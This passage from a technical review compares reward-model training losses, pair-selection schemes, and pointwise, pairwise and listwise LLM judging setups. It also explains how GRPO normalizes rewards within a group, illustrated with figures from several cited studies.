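Compression is also easy to correct. Multiplying all the rewards by ten, for example, has the same effect in PPO as dividing the penalty weight $\beta$ by ten. A fair comparison would have rescaled each model's scores to the same spread before using them as rewards. ListNet might still have won, because its model also matched the labels on 87% of pairs, against 76% for RankNet and 62% for squared error.

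Some of the reported figures conflict. For RoBERTa, a smaller model, ListNet's NDCG is 0.996 in one table and 0.891 in another. In the table with the higher figure, the squared-error, RankNet and ApproxNDCG results are identical to those for DeBERTa-v3, which exaggerates ListNet's lead. According to the abstract, pairwise losses are more robust to noisy human annotations, but ListNet came first on all four datasets with detailed results.

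### Choosing pairs for a role-play reward model

Instead of changing the loss, Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, kept the Bradley–Terry loss and varied the pairs. Their reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, judges chatbots that play a character such as Harry Potter. Trained annotators ranked five responses at each turn of a conversation, and Ding and colleagues split these rankings into pairs in three ways:

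| Pairs kept | Pairs per ranking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in the ranking | 4 | Did not converge reliably |
| Best against the rest, and the rest against worst | 7 | Improved early, then fluctuated |
| All pairs | 10 | Improved steadily for two passes through the data, then declined slightly |

The second method keeps more than the usual best-and-worst pair. For a ranking of A, B, C, D and E, it keeps every pair that includes A or E and drops the three pairs among B, C and D.

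Training on either of the larger sets of pairs worked better than training only on neighbours in the ranking. Neighbouring pairs also give biased scores under Plackett–Luce. Conflicting labels are a more likely cause of the difference than the weak gradients, from responses close in quality, that Ding and colleagues blame. Neighbours are the hardest responses to put in order, so annotators will often disagree about them, and the resulting gradients cancel out. The logistic loss actually gives a larger gradient for two responses with equal scores than for a pair already in the right order. The number of comparisons may also matter, since using all pairs gives the model two and a half times as many as using neighbours.

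Cleaner labels helped both of the better methods. Ding and colleagues used majority votes and a second check to remove uncertain judgements, then trained again. The model trained on all pairs learned faster and no longer declined in the third pass. Performance with the best-and-worst method fluctuated less and stopped falling.

They then had several experts re-examine the uncertain lists. Ranking all five responses was hard even for experienced annotators, so the experts confirmed only the best and worst, and discarded lists they could not decide on. Adding these best-versus-worst comparisons to the cleaned set of all pairs improved the model further. A developer could likewise use full rankings where annotators agree and only the best and worst responses where they don't.

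The final model ordered 88.3% of pairs correctly on Ding and colleagues' role-play benchmark, compared with 70.6% for the best open reward model they tested. They trained the final model from scratch on a much larger collection that included several other datasets, so the choice of pairs does not explain this gap.

Ding and colleagues write that listwise losses are often unstable on subjective data, but they did not train a model with one. Earlier work by Lee, Yi and Oh, which *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) summarises, gives some support for avoiding listwise losses. With the same ranked feedback, splitting the rankings into Bradley–Terry pairs needed less computation than the Plackett–Luce loss and worked better in practice.

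*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* also cites a result in favour of Plackett–Luce. Xu and Kankanhalli found that both Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce become fragile when preferences are nearly certain. Suppose A and C each beat B 99% of the time. Bradley–Terry then gives A a 50% chance of beating C. If A's win rate against B rises to 99.9%, that chance rises to 91%. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the listwise Plackett–Luce model is less sensitive to such changes, though not immune.

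### Judges that read several responses at once

A listwise judge reads several responses together and scores them all, whereas a reward model trained with a listwise loss usually reads one response at a time. For example, the ListNet models of Bailleux and colleagues score each explanation without seeing the other four. A listwise judge also doesn't need to have been trained on rankings, because a general language model can compare three responses when asked.

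Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, used language models as judges in reinforcement learning. The judge writes out its reasoning and then gives each response a score, which becomes the policy's reward. They tested four ways of presenting the responses to the judge:

- In pointwise judging, the judge reads one response at a time, and its score is the reward.
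- In exhaustive pairwise judging, the judge scores both responses in every possible pair. A response's reward is its average score over all its comparisons.
- In pivot-based judging, one response chosen at random serves as the pivot, and the judge compares each of the others only with that one.
- In listwise judging, the judge reads larger groups. Aggarwal and colleagues used every possible group of three.

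In both pairwise methods, the judge scores each pair in both orders, because judges can favour a response for its position. Suppose the judge gives response A scores of 8 and 7 when comparing it with B, and 9 and 8 when comparing it with C. Under exhaustive judging, A's reward is 8, the average of all four scores. If C is the pivot, A's reward is 8.5, the average of the two scores from its comparison with C. Using a pivot means that all the other responses are compared with the same one, which makes their rewards more consistent than if each were compared with a different random response.

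For $n$ responses, pointwise judging takes $n$ judgements, pivot-based judging takes $2(n-1)$, and exhaustive pairwise judging takes $n(n-1)$ when each pair appears in both orders. The number of groups of three is $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$, which grows with the cube of $n$.

To compare the methods, Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 prompts from real conversations, with another copy of the same model as the judge. The table gives the trained policy's win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and on two parts of Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 respectively. The number of judgements is for eight responses per prompt, their usual setting:

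| Judging method | Judgements | AlpacaEval | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 39.2% | 37.5% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Pointwise | 8 | 46.2% | 40.1% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
| Pairwise with a pivot | 14 | 42.8% | 41.0% | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| Exhaustive pairwise | 56 | 49.2% | 43.9% | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Groups of three | 56 | 48.1% | 42.0% | 10.1% | 13.1% |

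Exhaustive pairwise judging did better than pointwise judging in every column, but it took seven times as many judgements. Using a pivot needed far fewer, but its results were mixed, and it had the lowest raw AlpacaEval win rate of the four methods.

Groups of three helped only on the hard prompts, where the uncertainty ranges for 10.1% and 8.5% overlap slightly. With eight responses, groups of three and ordered pairs require the same number of judgements, but judging a group means reading three responses instead of two. With 16 responses, there would be 560 groups of three and 240 ordered pairs.

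Listwise judging needs many judgements here only because the judge reads every possible group. A judge that read all eight responses together, as *RewardAnything* does, would need only one. Aggarwal and colleagues did not test whether a judge can compare eight long responses reliably in one reading.

These win rates measure how well the policy writes after training, not how accurately the judge ranks. Aggarwal and colleagues report accuracy only for pointwise judges, which they tested on whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. Their trained 32-billion-parameter judge was 92% accurate when given a reference answer, about 10 percentage points more than without one.

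A conventional reward model can also compete with these judges. Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on pairs but scores each response separately, led to a win rate of 47.2% on AlpacaEval, or 43.0% with length control. This is close to the result for exhaustive pairwise judging, but the reward model needs only eight quick evaluations without written reasoning. It did worse on Arena-Hard, with 6.0% on hard prompts and 8.4% on creative writing.

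The responses that the judge learns from matter as well. Aggarwal and colleagues trained versions of a Qwen3-32B judge on solutions from different models, then used each to train the same 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics:

| Judge | Policy's average score on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| No policy training | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, no judge training | 41.9% |
| Trained on a Llama model's solutions | 41.1% |
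| Trained on Qwen3-8B's solutions | 40.4% |
| Trained on the policy's own solutions | 43.4% |

Every trained judge became more accurate on new solutions from the model whose solutions it was trained on. But only the judge trained on the policy's own solutions led to a better policy than the untrained judge did. A developer who compares judges on a fixed dataset could therefore choose one that is worse for training the policy.

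### Several responses per prompt without a ranking loss

Aggarwal and colleagues trained these policies with GRPO. Roitman describes it as ranking a group of responses to each prompt, but it needs only their rewards, which it standardises within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response. If four responses have rewards of 8, 6, 5 and 1, the mean is 5 and the advantages are 1.18, 0.39, 0 and −1.57.

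As in a listwise loss, the push on one response depends on the others in its group. But GRPO never compares the probabilities that the policy gives to the different responses. Under the Plackett–Luce loss, the pushes fade once the policy has the responses in the right order by a wide margin. Under GRPO, the advantages are the same whether the policy already favours the best response or almost never writes it. (GRPO also limits how far each update can move the policy.)

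GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the advantages. This normalization would therefore remove most of the score compression that Bailleux and colleagues observed. For the five explanations in the guitar example, the squared-error scores give advantages of 1.03, 1.03, 0.17, −0.69 and −1.54. The ListNet scores, whose range is 26 times as large, give 1.42, 0.70, 0.01, −0.72 and −1.41. The main difference is in the top two explanations, which the squared-error model scored the same to two decimal places.

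However, when all the responses in a group are about equally good, the division turns tiny and possibly meaningless differences in reward into full-sized advantages. Some versions of GRPO, including one that Aggarwal and colleagues use for a different task, leave out the division, so the size of the gaps between rewards matters again.

In that task, the policy writes several solutions to a problem and then combines them into a final answer, so it needs at least one good solution to work from. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore reward solutions based on whether a set of $k$ contains a correct one. If six of eight solutions are correct, every set of four contains a correct one, and all the advantages are zero. If only two are correct, some sets of four contain none, so training still makes the correct solutions more likely. This reward fits how the system will use the solutions and doesn't require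 ranking them.
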